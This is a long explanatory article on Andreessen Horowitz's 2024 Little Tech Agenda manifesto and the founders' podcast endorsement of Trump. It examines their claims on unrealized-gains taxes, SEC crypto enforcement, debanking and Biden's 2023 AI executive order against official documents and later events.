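# The Ben &amp; Marc Show's July 2024 Trump endorsement and the Little Tech Agenda

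## How Andreessen Horowitz entered politics and what the Little Tech Agenda says (December 2023 to July 2024)

The Little Tech Agenda is a political manifesto that the American venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published on 5 July 2024. It argues that bad government policy had become the main threat to technology startups, and that startups needed someone to defend them in politics. Eleven days later, Andreessen and Horowitz used their podcast, The Ben & Marc Show, to explain why this view led them to support Donald Trump over Joe Biden in that year's presidential election. The argument over what they said about Biden's plans for taxes, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence (AI) has continued since the election.

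### The firm and how it earns money

Andreessen became known in his twenties as a founder of Netscape, which made one of the first commercial web browsers, according to a Hoover Institution biography. He later co-founded the software company Opsware, which Horowitz ran as chief executive. In 2009 the two men started Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). By its own description, the firm managed $42 billion in spring 2024 and invested in companies from their first months to their late growth, in fields that included AI, crypto, health care and finance. The encyclopedia article *Andreessen Horowitz* lists $90 billion under management by January 2026.

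A venture capital firm typically collects money from outside investors and buys minority stakes in young private companies. Most return little, so a few large successes have to make up for the rest. Shares in a private company are hard to trade, so the money usually comes back only when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. If a fund owns 20 per cent of a startup and Google buys it for $500 million, the fund receives $100 million, and the venture firm keeps part of the profit. Venture capitalists therefore have a direct stake in three subjects the manifesto covers: how the government taxes gains, how it regulates the industries in their portfolios, and whether it lets big companies buy small ones.

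The firm publishes the podcast itself. The episode list on a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast* page begins in August 2023, and for some months the founders talked mostly about universities, Hollywood, crypto and how to build a company. On most episodes they talk to each other, without an interviewer to press them.

### From a blog post to a super PAC

On 14 December 2023, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that a16z would support political candidates for the first time. He described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone who favoured an optimistic future built on technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He wrote that Big Tech (large established companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta) already had plenty of representation in Washington and used it to pursue regulatory capture, which means shaping rules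 to protect established companies from competitors. He argued that startups therefore needed their own voice.

Horowitz accepted some regulation. He praised the internet rules of the 1990s, which in his view let an industry grow while protecting consumers, and blamed nuclear power rules for killing that industry. He wanted AI systems to obey existing law, without new limits on "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D" (FLOPs are a measure of computation). For crypto he asked for clear rules that would drive out bad actors, and for biology he wanted lighter rules than the existing ones, which he thought harmed more people than they saved. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023) noted the same day that the firm was known for its large investments in all three fields. An essay in Tech Policy Press the following week argued that the programme amounted to as little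 tax on venture profits and as little regulation of venture portfolios as possible.

Within days, a16z crypto, the firm's crypto arm, announced a gift to Fairshake in *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*. Fairshake is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. According to FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*, the group registered in 2023, is funded by donations from crypto companies and executives, and generally supports politicians whose policies favour the industry. The firm wrote that it would not control how Fairshake spent the money. It said it was giving because only a crypto lobby could offset the lobbies of the big banks and Big Tech, an argument the manifesto later repeated in broader terms.

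On 30 May 2024 Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto arm, announced another $25 million for Fairshake and its sister committees, bringing the firm's total to $47 million. Schwartz (2024) reported in Fortune that the arm was a $7.6 billion business, so the donation was about a third of one per cent of the assets whose regulation it might influence.

Fairshake took in $85.0 million in May 2024, according to its official filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024). All but about $9,300 came from a16z, the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the trading firm Jump Crypto. Andreessen sits on Coinbase's board, according to VectorShift's career profile, *Marc L. Andreessen*. Fairshake ended the month with $107 million in hand.

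The same filing lists the $25 million from the firm and then, as memo items, $12.5 million beside each founder's name, which confused later reporting. The memo items only record who owns the firm, but a16z crypto later warned that databases were counting them as extra personal gifts. It wrote that, as of August 2024, the firm had given to Fairshake but the founders personally had not. The sums were large even without double counting, and Fortune (2024) placed the two men among the ten biggest donors of the election cycle.

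Fairshake paid for attack ads against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman critical of crypto, who lost California's Senate primary in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Donates $25 Million to Fairshake PAC* (2024). Just before the November 2024 election, Andreessen Horowitz pledged Fairshake more than $23 million for the 2026 midterms, according to Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024).

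The founders also took the case to their own audience in *Politics & the Future of Tech*, a 2 April 2024 episode of The Ben & Marc Show. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed why Big Tech's political interests often conflict with a good technological future and why the world needs "decentralized AI". The show notes referred listeners to Horowitz's December post. By spring, most of the manifesto's thinking was already public, though the firm did not yet have a name for its side.

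### What the manifesto says

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) introduces the term "Little Tech" in its first line. Andreessen and Horowitz use it to mean technology startups, as opposed to Big Tech incumbents. They set no size or age limit, and their examples of startups range from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla.

They then said the firm would support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work in good faith with those in the middle, regardless of their party or their positions on other issues. The manifesto names no candidate, but readers could have worked out on 5 July that a voter who ignores every other issue can end up backing almost any candidate.

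The Little Tech Agenda's main argument is that the United States led the twentieth century in technology, in its economy and in military strength, and that these depend on one another. Technology makes the economy richer and the military stronger, growth pays for research and weapons, and military dominance protects the other two from foreign threats. The paper calls startups the "vanguard" of technology. On this account, national security suffers if startups falter, which makes a dispute over the rules for venture-backed companies, in its words, a "first class political issue".

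In the Little Tech Agenda's account, a startup can design from scratch, but incumbents have better brands, more customers and more money. If the startup wins, it becomes an incumbent and lobbies for laws that newcomers cannot afford to comply with. The Agenda argues that this leaves many markets with monopolies and cartels that the government enforces. Competition weakens, then innovation, then productivity growth, which slows the improvement in ordinary people's lives and turns politics into a zero-sum fight. Andreessen and Horowitz already saw signs of this in the rising prices and stagnant quality of health care, education and housing.

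The American government, they continued, had become far more hostile to startups than it used to be. They made six complaints:

- Regulators use investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain, the technology behind crypto.
- Regulators are getting a green light to do the same to AI.
- Regulators press banks to cut off startups and founders they dislike, a practice that critics call debanking.
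- Regulators punish startups by blocking big companies from buying them.
- The government as a customer, above all in defence and intelligence, favours big incumbents more than ever.
- The government proposes to tax unrealized capital gains, the rise in value of assets that their owners have not yet sold, which "would absolutely kill" startups and venture capital alike.

They offered no case, statute or agency by name for any of these, so a reader in July 2024 had to take them on trust or go and look. The six positive proposals are broader:

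- Reform the regulation of health care, education and housing to strip incumbents of their protection.
- Rebuild American manufacturing around automation and AI, and bring whole industries back to the country.
- Let new companies remake the defence industry with autonomous and AI-based systems.
- Change environmental rules to encourage nuclear power.
- Admit more highly skilled immigrants, including foreign graduates of American universities.
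- Put the whole government behind the success of American technology companies abroad, against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU".

The last proposal covers American technology companies of every size, so Big Tech would benefit from it too.

### The productivity argument

The manifesto relies heavily on productivity growth, its only economic measure. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that after fifty years of computers and the internet, productivity grows more slowly than it did before the 1970s. Economists broadly accept that. But the manifesto complains that the government has *recently* turned on startups, and the slowdown began half a century too early to be a result. During those slow decades, venture capital and startups also grew from a local Californian habit into a global industry. If startups drive growth, the manifesto needs to explain why productivity growth stayed slow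 as they spread, and the only explanation it offers is regulatory capture.

Capture could still explain part of the slow growth. A gradual build-up of protective rules since the 1970s would fit the timing much better than anything the Biden administration did, and health care and housing are reasonable places to look for it. But slow growth could also have several other causes, including an ageing workforce and the easiest inventions having come first, and Andreessen and Horowitz don't rule any of them out.

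The six complaints also don't fully match the diagnosis. None covers health care, education or housing, where the founders see capture most clearly. Only the complaint about government purchasing plainly describes incumbents using the state against newcomers. The complaint about acquisitions describes nearly the reverse, because regulators are hindering incumbents that want to buy. The crypto and AI complaints could be cases of capture if banks or large AI companies had asked for the rules, but showing that would take evidence of who lobbied for what, which the productivity figures don't provide.

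### Who speaks for startups?

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, thought the economics was beside the point. Six days after the manifesto appeared, Karpf (2024) called it "just a VC wish list" in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. He asked why decades of slow productivity growth had become a problem only once venture capitalists began to worry about their portfolios. He argued that a16z manages other people's money and spends on politics to raise the value of what it owns. In his account, the firm wants crypto to regulate itself and the government to leave AI alone because it holds investments in both, and it also hopes the government will buy from its companies. He also said the firm opposes Big Tech when it competes with a16z's startups but welcomes it as a buyer, because investors get paid when a startup is sold.

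That last point seriously weakens the "Little Tech" label. According to the manifesto, incumbents try to "strangle startup competition in the cradle". Buying a competitor is one way to do that. Andreessen and Horowitz could answer that fewer investors would fund startups if they could not later sell them, and that founders and employees, who also own shares, want to be able to sell too. This is a serious argument, and a regulator who blocked every purchase would probably reduce the number of new companies. But it concerns returns to owners, while the manifesto's case for startups rests on the competition they bring. Those two interests align while a startup is growing but can conflict when a company like Google offers to buy it.

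Andreessen has also been a director of Meta since 2008, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Shareholders re-elected him in May 2026 with about 96 per cent of the votes cast for or against him, based on the figures in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Meta's *Director's Dealing 2025* (2025) lists him as indirectly holding 48,773 Meta shares. A director has a legal duty to act in the company's interest, so when Meta and its small rivals disagree, Andreessen owes loyalty to both sides. The manifesto does not mention his board seat. The technology writer Mike Masnick thought this conflict made the whole Little Tech message unconvincing, and his *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) calls Meta "the most anti-little tech company around". The seat does not make the firm's arguments about regulation false, but it does mean that the firm cannot simply present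 itself as the startups' side against Big Tech.

Karpf overreached in places too. He wrote that the agenda's real target was a Federal Trade Commission that prevents outright fraud. But the manifesto doesn't ask the FTC to stop preventing fraud, and Horowitz's December post had called for rules to remove bad actors from crypto. A financial motive also doesn't settle whether a policy is good. More skilled immigration, for example, would help a16z's portfolio and might well help the country.

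The manifesto's strongest claim is that startups suffer partly because they "do not show up in Washington D.C." the way big companies do. Andreessen and Horowitz also blamed deliberate decisions and drift. The claim about Washington is plausible, since a company with twelve employees is much less likely to have a lobbyist than one with a hundred thousand. Center for Humane Technology's *Tech's Big Money Campaign is Getting Pushback* (2024) described the technology industry as the second-biggest lobbying power in the capital, but that description covers the whole industry. If most of that power belongs to the largest companies, it supports Andreessen and Horowitz's complaint.

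The claim does not make a16z the natural spokesman for Little Tech. By July 2024 the firm's largest known political contribution had gone to a committee for a single industry, crypto, alongside money from Coinbase and Ripple, neither of which is a small startup. Startups outside crypto got little from that, and any that wanted protection from a Big Tech takeover had reason to want the merger policy a16z was fighting. The firm itself has since become prominent in politics. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that by 2026 it had put another $47.5 million into Fairshake's network and $50 million into Leading the Future, a similar group for AI. In June of that year Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, reported that Andreessen had taken a seat on the Defense Policy Board, which helps shape decisions in which his firm has billions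 of dollars at stake.

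## The 16 July episode: the endorsement and the claims about taxes and crypto

The 85-minute endorsement episode came out on Tuesday 16 July 2024, three days after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Andreessen and Horowitz called it "The Little Tech Agenda: Biden vs. Trump" in the podcast feed and "Trump Vs. Biden: Tech Policy" on the firm's website, so the two listings can look like separate episodes. On the website, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) promised to compare the candidates on startups, crypto, AI and taxes, discuss the shooting, and reveal whom they would support.

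Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in the episode. Hetzner, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported for Fortune that the two men made it to explain themselves to partners, friends and even family, and that Horowitz apologised to his mother on air. A notice on the firm's page attributes the views to the speakers, not to a16z. But Horowitz had announced the political programme on the firm's behalf in December, so few listeners are likely to have given the distinction much weight.

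### Dinner at Bedminster

Ten days before the recording, Andreessen and Horowitz had a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. Masnick quotes Andreessen's account of it at length. Since the hosts discussed the shooting, they must have recorded between 13 and 16 July, which puts the dinner between about 3 and 6 July. The manifesto, which promised to back friends of startups in either party, appeared on 5 July. Andreessen and Horowitz may still have been undecided that week, but readers of the manifesto could not have known that the two men were dining with one of the two candidates at about the time they published it.

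Besides having dinner with Trump, both men had got to know his daughter Ivanka, her husband Jared Kushner and their children, Horowitz told listeners. He said Ivanka and the children had just visited his house. Andreessen said the shooting hit harder for people who knew the family. Masnick writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but the passages he quotes support only the weaker claim that the three men went through the platform's section on innovation and Trump confirmed it. That section covered AI and promised to end what Republicans called an unlawful crackdown on crypto.

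Biden, by contrast, had not met them, though Horowitz said they had tried. He said they had also asked at least half a dozen times to meet Gary Gensler, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that he had asked an office mate of Gensler's from MIT to intervene. CryptoSlate's *Andreessen, Horowitz criticize Biden's crypto regulations, reveal why they backed Trump* adds that Senator Elizabeth Warren also refused to meet them. According to CryptoRank's repost of that article, Andreessen had worked with Bill Clinton and Al Gore on the early commercial internet and expected better treatment.

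Masnick thinks Andreessen and Horowitz were really upset about their lack of access to the administration and used policy as an excuse. He cites the investor Jason Calacanis, who said Silicon Valley was angry at Biden because he "didn't return their calls". Calacanis was talking about his peers in general, so we can't tell from his remark what motivated Andreessen and Horowitz. The administration had also hardly shut them out. By Horowitz's account, they had met the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

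The complaint about Gensler is stronger. He was telling crypto companies to come in and register while refusing to meet one of their biggest investors. But the SEC had been suing Coinbase since June 2023, and Andreessen sat on Coinbase's board. A regulator has obvious reasons to avoid a private meeting with a director of a company he is suing.

### The "final straw"

Andreessen said one tax proposal had tipped his decision "on top of everything else". Biden's Treasury wanted a 25 per cent minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, with unrealized gains counted as income. According to Hetzner, Andreessen reasoned that a founder's wealth is mostly stock in one private company, so it rises on paper when investors buy in at a higher price. Founders whose wealth passed $100 million would owe the tax but have no cash to pay it, so they would have to keep selling parts of their companies.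 Sensible people would work for Google instead, and venture capital would end. The tax base would then shrink until, as Horowitz put it, "we're Argentina". Andreessen also expected the threshold to fall and the rate to rise.

The details are in the U.S. Treasury's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals*, an annual volume known as the Green Book. Under existing law, owners pay tax on a gain only when they sell. If they die first, the law usually resets the cost of the asset to its value at death, and nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain. The Treasury argued that this left many very rich people with lower effective tax rates than ordinary workers and encouraged them to hold on to old investments. In a press release, the U.S. Treasury (2024) described the targets as the top 0.01 per cent.

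Take a founder who owns $150 million of shares in a private company. The shares cost her almost nothing, and she has little else.

Under the tax as the podcast described it, she would owe 25 per cent of $150 million, or $37.5 million, in cash. She would have to sell a quarter of her shares to pay it, plus more to cover the ordinary tax on that sale, assuming she could find a buyer.

The Green Book gives a different answer, starting with the phase-in. The total minimum tax on her could not exceed twice the 25 per cent rate multiplied by her wealth above $100 million:

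2 × 0.25 × ($150 million − $100 million) = $25 million

The full rate would apply only from $200 million. She could also pay the first year's bill in nine equal annual instalments of about $2.8 million.

Suppose that no investor puts a new price on the company in the second year. The Treasury would then raise the assumed value of her shares by the five-year Treasury interest rate plus two percentage points. If that made 6 per cent, her stake would count as $159 million and the cap would rise to $29.5 million. She would owe another $4.5 million, payable over five years at $900,000 a year. Her cash bill in year two would be about $3.7 million. (The phase-in has an odd side effect here: between $100 million and $200 million, each extra dollar of paper wealth adds 50 cents of tax.)

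These payments would also count towards a later tax. If she sold everything for $150 million, she would owe $35.7 million at the existing top rate of 23.8 per cent, minus what she had already paid. If the shares lost their value, the Treasury would give refunds, which would first go towards cancelling unpaid instalments.

But she probably wouldn't choose that route, because the Treasury had written an exception for people in her position. Anyone with less than 20 per cent of their wealth in tradable assets, such as listed shares, could leave private holdings out of the calculation. She would then owe nothing on her company until she sold it, when she would pay the ordinary tax plus a deferral charge of up to 10 per cent of the gain, or up to $15 million here. If the company failed, she would owe no charge because there would be no gain.

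| The founder with $150 million in private shares | Minimum tax for the first year | Cash due for that year | Effect when she sells for $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax as the podcast described it | $37.5 million | $37.5 million | |
| Green Book, paying in instalments | $25 million | About $2.8 million | Earlier payments reduce the ordinary tax of $35.7 million |
| Green Book, using the illiquid option | None | None | Ordinary tax plus a charge of up to $15 million |

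So the founder Andreessen described would not have faced the forced yearly sales on which most of his argument rests, as Hetzner reports it. A smaller objection remains, which is that the deferral charge could raise the tax on her gain from 23.8 per cent to as much as 33.8 per cent. A charge that falls only on big successes does make founding a company somewhat less attractive compared with a salary at Google.

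Valuation is also a fair worry. Investors in a funding round usually buy preferred shares, which get paid first if the company does badly, so the price of a round can overstate what a founder's common shares are worth. The automatic increase would also raise the paper value of a struggling company, although the proposal allowed for appeals. These problems mostly affect founders who own too much listed stock to use the exception, and they could sell some of that stock to pay the tax.

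Andreessen's prediction that the rate would creep up has some precedent, since it had already risen from 20 per cent in Biden's first version, in 2022. The threshold stayed at $100 million. The claim that venture capital "just ends" is much weaker, because university endowments and pension funds supply a good deal of the industry's money, and a minimum tax on rich individuals would not have applied to them.

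Another proposal in the same volume would have cost her more, and an argument based on it would have been less dramatic but much harder to rebut. Together with two related changes, the proposal would have raised the top rate on long-term capital gains to 44.6 per cent. The tax on a $150 million sale would have risen from $36 million to roughly $67 million, an increase about twice the largest possible deferral charge.

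None of this was close to becoming law. The law firm Proskauer (2024) pointed out that the Green Book was not legislation and that Congress would have to pass each item. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2024), expected no action while Republicans controlled the House. Democrats held both chambers when Biden first proposed the tax, but Congress didn't pass it then or later. Andreessen could reasonably treat an official budget proposal as a sign of what a second Biden term might attempt, but passing it would have required a more willing Congress than Biden had ever had.

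### The fight with the SEC

On crypto, the two men complained about things that had already happened. They said the SEC was "going outside the law" to crush an industry by suing companies one at a time.

The legal question is whether a crypto token is a security, like a share. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, a deal counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Gensler thought that most tokens met the test and that companies issuing or trading them therefore had to register with the SEC. The companies replied that registration rules designed for shares could not work for tokens, and they asked for new ones. The SEC mostly sued instead. Other companies then had to guess what was legal by reading the complaints, which critics call regulation by lawsuit.

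The courts did not treat the SEC's approach as lawless. In March 2024 a federal judge in New York let most of the agency's case against Coinbase go ahead. But the complaint about confusion was well founded, because federal judges disagreed about the rule and a startup with one lawyer was unlikely to work it out. In July 2023 a judge in the same court had ruled that Ripple did not sell securities when it sold tokens to the public on exchanges. Less than three weeks later, a colleague rejected that reasoning in another case.

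The second dispute concerned Staff Accounting Bulletin 121 (SAB 121), which the SEC's staff issued in March 2022. When a bank holds shares for a customer, they normally stay off the bank's own balance sheet. Under SAB 121, companies holding crypto for customers had to put it on theirs, so a bank with $1 billion of customers' bitcoin would have to record a $1 billion liability and a matching asset. Because banks must generally hold capital against their assets, this made storing crypto very expensive for them. The staff argued that hacks, lost keys and unsettled bankruptcy law made these holdings unusually risky.

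In May 2024 both chambers of Congress voted to overturn the bulletin. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, voted in favor. Biden vetoed the resolution on 31 May, saying it would weaken the SEC's power to protect investors. The House failed to override the veto five days before the podcast came out. DL News listed the veto among the administration's signs of disapproval, along with a plan to close a tax loophole for crypto traders.

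Andreessen said the rule existed to keep banks away from digital assets, according to CryptoRank. That describes the rule's effect well, but his claim about intent is harder to support, since the staff gave reasons that many customers of failed crypto companies would have recognised by the end of 2022. The firm's interest was mixed, because keeping banks out also protected specialist custodians from competition, and Coinbase was one of the largest.

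### Debanking and the FDIC letters

Andreessen gave a figure for the manifesto's debanking accusation in November 2024, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that banks had cut off 30 tech founders backed by his firm. Two crypto advocates, Carter and Campbell (2024), repeated his figure in an opinion piece and noted that several crypto executives had then come forward with their own stories. Checking Andreessen's figure would require a list of the founders, their banks and the reasons they were cut off.

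Documents from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, bear on the wider charge. Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC sent letters to about two dozen of the banks it supervises, asking them to pause or not expand their crypto activity while it reviewed the risks. Coinbase sued to obtain the letters, and the FDIC released redacted copies in December 2024 and many more documents in February 2025. Travis Hill, a critic of the old policy who was acting chairman by then, said that banks with crypto plans had almost always met resistance and had sometimes waited months for a reply.

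The letters show that officials did hold banks back, privately and without a public rule. That was a serious vindication for the industry. But the letters mostly concern products the banks themselves wanted to offer, such as letting customers buy bitcoin through a banking app. Asking a bank not to sell bitcoin is different from telling it to close a founder's current account. In January 2023, the FDIC and two other regulators said publicly that they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any particular type of customer.

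Informal pressure could still have led banks to close accounts. A bank that has received a pause letter may well decide that crypto clients aren't worth the trouble, and banks rarely explain such decisions. This makes the accusation believable for crypto companies, but it lends less support to the manifesto's version, which was not limited to crypto.

### What the regulators were worried about

Hetzner pointed out that the hosts left out why officials had become so wary. In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Six months earlier, the failure of the TerraUSD and Luna tokens had wiped out about $40 billion in market value. In March 2023 there was a run on Silicon Valley Bank, which Hetzner partly blames on venture capital firms. Silvergate and Signature, two banks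 with many crypto clients, collapsed the same month.

The industry can reasonably reply that FTX's main exchange operated from the Bahamas, and that clearer American rules might have kept more customers on supervised exchanges in the United States. FTX's collapse also can't explain all of the regulators' caution, because SAB 121 and the first FDIC letters came months earlier. Still, the losses made caution easy to defend, and an account of an unprovoked "brutal assault" on a young industry should have addressed them.

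The hosts were open about their financial stake in the outcome. Horowitz said on air that the firm was the largest crypto investor in the world. On its website, the firm also warns that it acts in its own financial interest in any token project, and that this interest may differ from that of other token holders. Gensler's SEC saw itself as protecting those other holders.

### Crypto policy since 2025

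The agencies did most of what Andreessen and Horowitz wanted within weeks of Trump's return to office. The SEC withdrew SAB 121 on 23 January 2025, three days after the inauguration, and dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase on 27 February. In March the FDIC told banks they no longer needed to notify it before starting permitted crypto business. Paul Atkins, Trump's choice to lead the SEC, had advised the crypto industry, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

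A later president could reverse all of that, so the industry also wanted laws. It got one in July 2025, when Trump signed the GENIUS Act. The act covers stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. It requires issuers to back them fully with cash or similarly safe assets. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for it.

The larger bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would settle the question behind the SEC lawsuits by dividing oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives. As NPR explained, the CFTC would get most of the authority even though it is far smaller, and critics think the industry prefers the CFTC for that reason. Crypto executives deny this.

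The House passed the bill by 294 votes to 134 on 17 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line*. The Senate Agriculture Committee advanced a version in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Senate Banking Committee followed in May by 15 votes to 9, according to *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*, from Senator Lummis's office.

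When the full Senate voted on 15 September 2026, supporters needed 60 votes to take up the bill but got 49, with 50 against. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Cynthia Lummis, the Republican senator who had done the most to write it, said "It's over", though CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026) noted that the bill stayed on the Senate's calendar. By November she was arguing for it again, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

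The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. On 1 December two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, raised the possibility of a new version next year, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026).

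## The claims about Biden's plans for AI, and the dispute over what officials said

Andreessen and Horowitz expected the government to treat AI as it had treated crypto. They spent about twenty minutes of the July episode on the subject, more than half of it on Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 AI order), which Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. The chapter list from The Ben & Marc Show (2024) calls this part "Discussion on Executive Order limiting math operations in AI". The order did not limit how many operations anyone could run, but the two men understood it much as the phrase suggests.

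### The July claims

Hetzner reported that Andreessen told listeners the administration was about to create "an OPEC of AI". OPEC is a group of oil-exporting countries that agree on how much to pump to keep prices up. In this analogy, a few companies such as Microsoft and Google would control the most powerful AI, and rules would keep everyone else out. Andreessen wondered aloud whether officials were acting out of ignorance or malevolence.

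Both men wanted the government to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. On this view, a bank that uses a model to discriminate against borrowers breaks the same law as a bank that discriminates without one, so no special rule is needed. According to the transcript that Masnick quotes, Horowitz compared writing rules in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. He thought the government should step in once something happened that needed regulating.

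Regulating uses of AI works well when the user is a bank that can be sued, but less well for open-weight models. Anyone can download one, and the authorities may not find a person misusing it until the damage is done. The 2023 AI order also covered uses, directing agencies to apply existing law to AI in housing, hiring and health care, so the choice between regulating uses and regulating models was less clear-cut than the hosts suggested.

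Andreessen and Horowitz said they had warned officials in a private conversation that regulating AI would end in banning parts of mathematics. According to Andreessen, the officials replied, "verbatim", that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and would do the same to any mathematics it thought was heading somewhere bad. He said he couldn't tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

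Trump had given them a much simpler view of AI at the Bedminster dinner. Horowitz recalled him saying that AI "is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because it would be very bad if China won. The Republican platform, which Andreessen read aloud on the show, promised to repeal the 2023 AI order and to support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Neither Trump's remark nor the platform explained how to handle the dangers of AI.

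### What the 2023 AI order required

The order's main requirement for AI developers was to report to the government. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from companies. A company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than a set amount of computation. It also had to describe how it protected the model from theft and share the results of its safety tests.

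The order set three thresholds, which the department could later change:

- 10^26 operations in total for training a general model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- a capacity of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of connected chips in one data centre

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Reaching the first threshold would therefore take:

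10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Training a model that reaches the threshold would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and would take a company with 10,000 chips more than nine months. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold, and no model publicly known in July 2024 had crossed it.

A startup with a dozen employees therefore had nothing to report unless it worked in biology. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, or about $140,000 of computing by the same arithmetic, which plenty of startups could afford. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a young company founded by former Meta researchers, announced a protein model that had used about ten times the threshold. That model would have been a much better example of the order applying to Little Tech than any example involving Microsoft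 or Google.

But EvolutionaryScale only had to file a report. Under the 2023 AI order, a company could release its model the same day it reported, even if the safety tests had gone badly, because the order gave the Commerce Department no power to block the release. Under a licensing system, a company must wait for an official's approval, as a drug company does before selling a new medicine.

Press accounts have both overstated and understated what the order required. Hetzner wrote that it regulated who could operate the largest supercomputers, but their owners only had to disclose the machines' location and power. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) described the order's contents as voluntary commitments, but companies above the thresholds were required to report.

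Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the platform had promised. Three days later he signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounted. The new order directed officials to find and undo agency actions taken under Biden's. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

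### Was the government building a cartel?

The 2023 AI order put no cap on the number of AI companies or on what they could produce. According to a White House statement, it told agencies to promote competition in AI and started a pilot scheme to give researchers and smaller companies computing power and data.

The statement describes a meeting on AI competition that Lael Brainard, Biden's chief economic adviser, held in January 2024. Participants worried that too few companies controlled the supply of chips, cloud computing, talent and data. They discussed the risk of collusion and the need to scrutinise partnerships across the industry, while officials from the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department listened. Holding such a meeting seems hard to reconcile with planning a cartel. But most of the fourteen outside guests listed came from campaign groups and universities, and the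 only one from a business worked for Yelp. Andreessen and Horowitz could fairly object that the administration was discussing how to help new AI companies without inviting any.

In a report on 30 July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, the Commerce Department recommended no restrictions on open-weight models for the time being. Biden's order had asked the department to study the risks and benefits of publishing a powerful model's weights, and how the government should respond. The department found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and it recommended that the government watch for growing risks and be ready to act. Horowitz had asked for much the same approach on the podcast, where he said the government should regulate when a real problem appeared.

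Still, the founders had some reason to fear licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for a licensing system that September. A leading company asking for its own industry to be licensed is what the manifesto means by regulatory capture, and Altman's testimony supports the founders' argument better than Biden's executive order does.

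The investor David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, argued in 2025 that reporting could turn into a cartel. In a conversation on the a16z podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he said reporting rules lead to a system in which companies need Washington's approval before each release. New models come out every three or four months, while approvals can take years. This would favor companies with large government affairs teams, which startups don't have.

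In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to much of the world. Sacks could cite this rule, which shows that Biden's officials were willing to license parts of the AI industry. But it covered exports, left American startups free to train models at home, and exempted open-weight models from its separate controls on exporting model weights. Sacks's argument about reporting remains an untested prediction because Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

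### What secrecy did to physics

The comparison with physics has a basis in a real law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it illegal to share most information about designing nuclear weapons, making their fuel or using that fuel to generate power. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law can cover an idea from the moment someone has it, even if they have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

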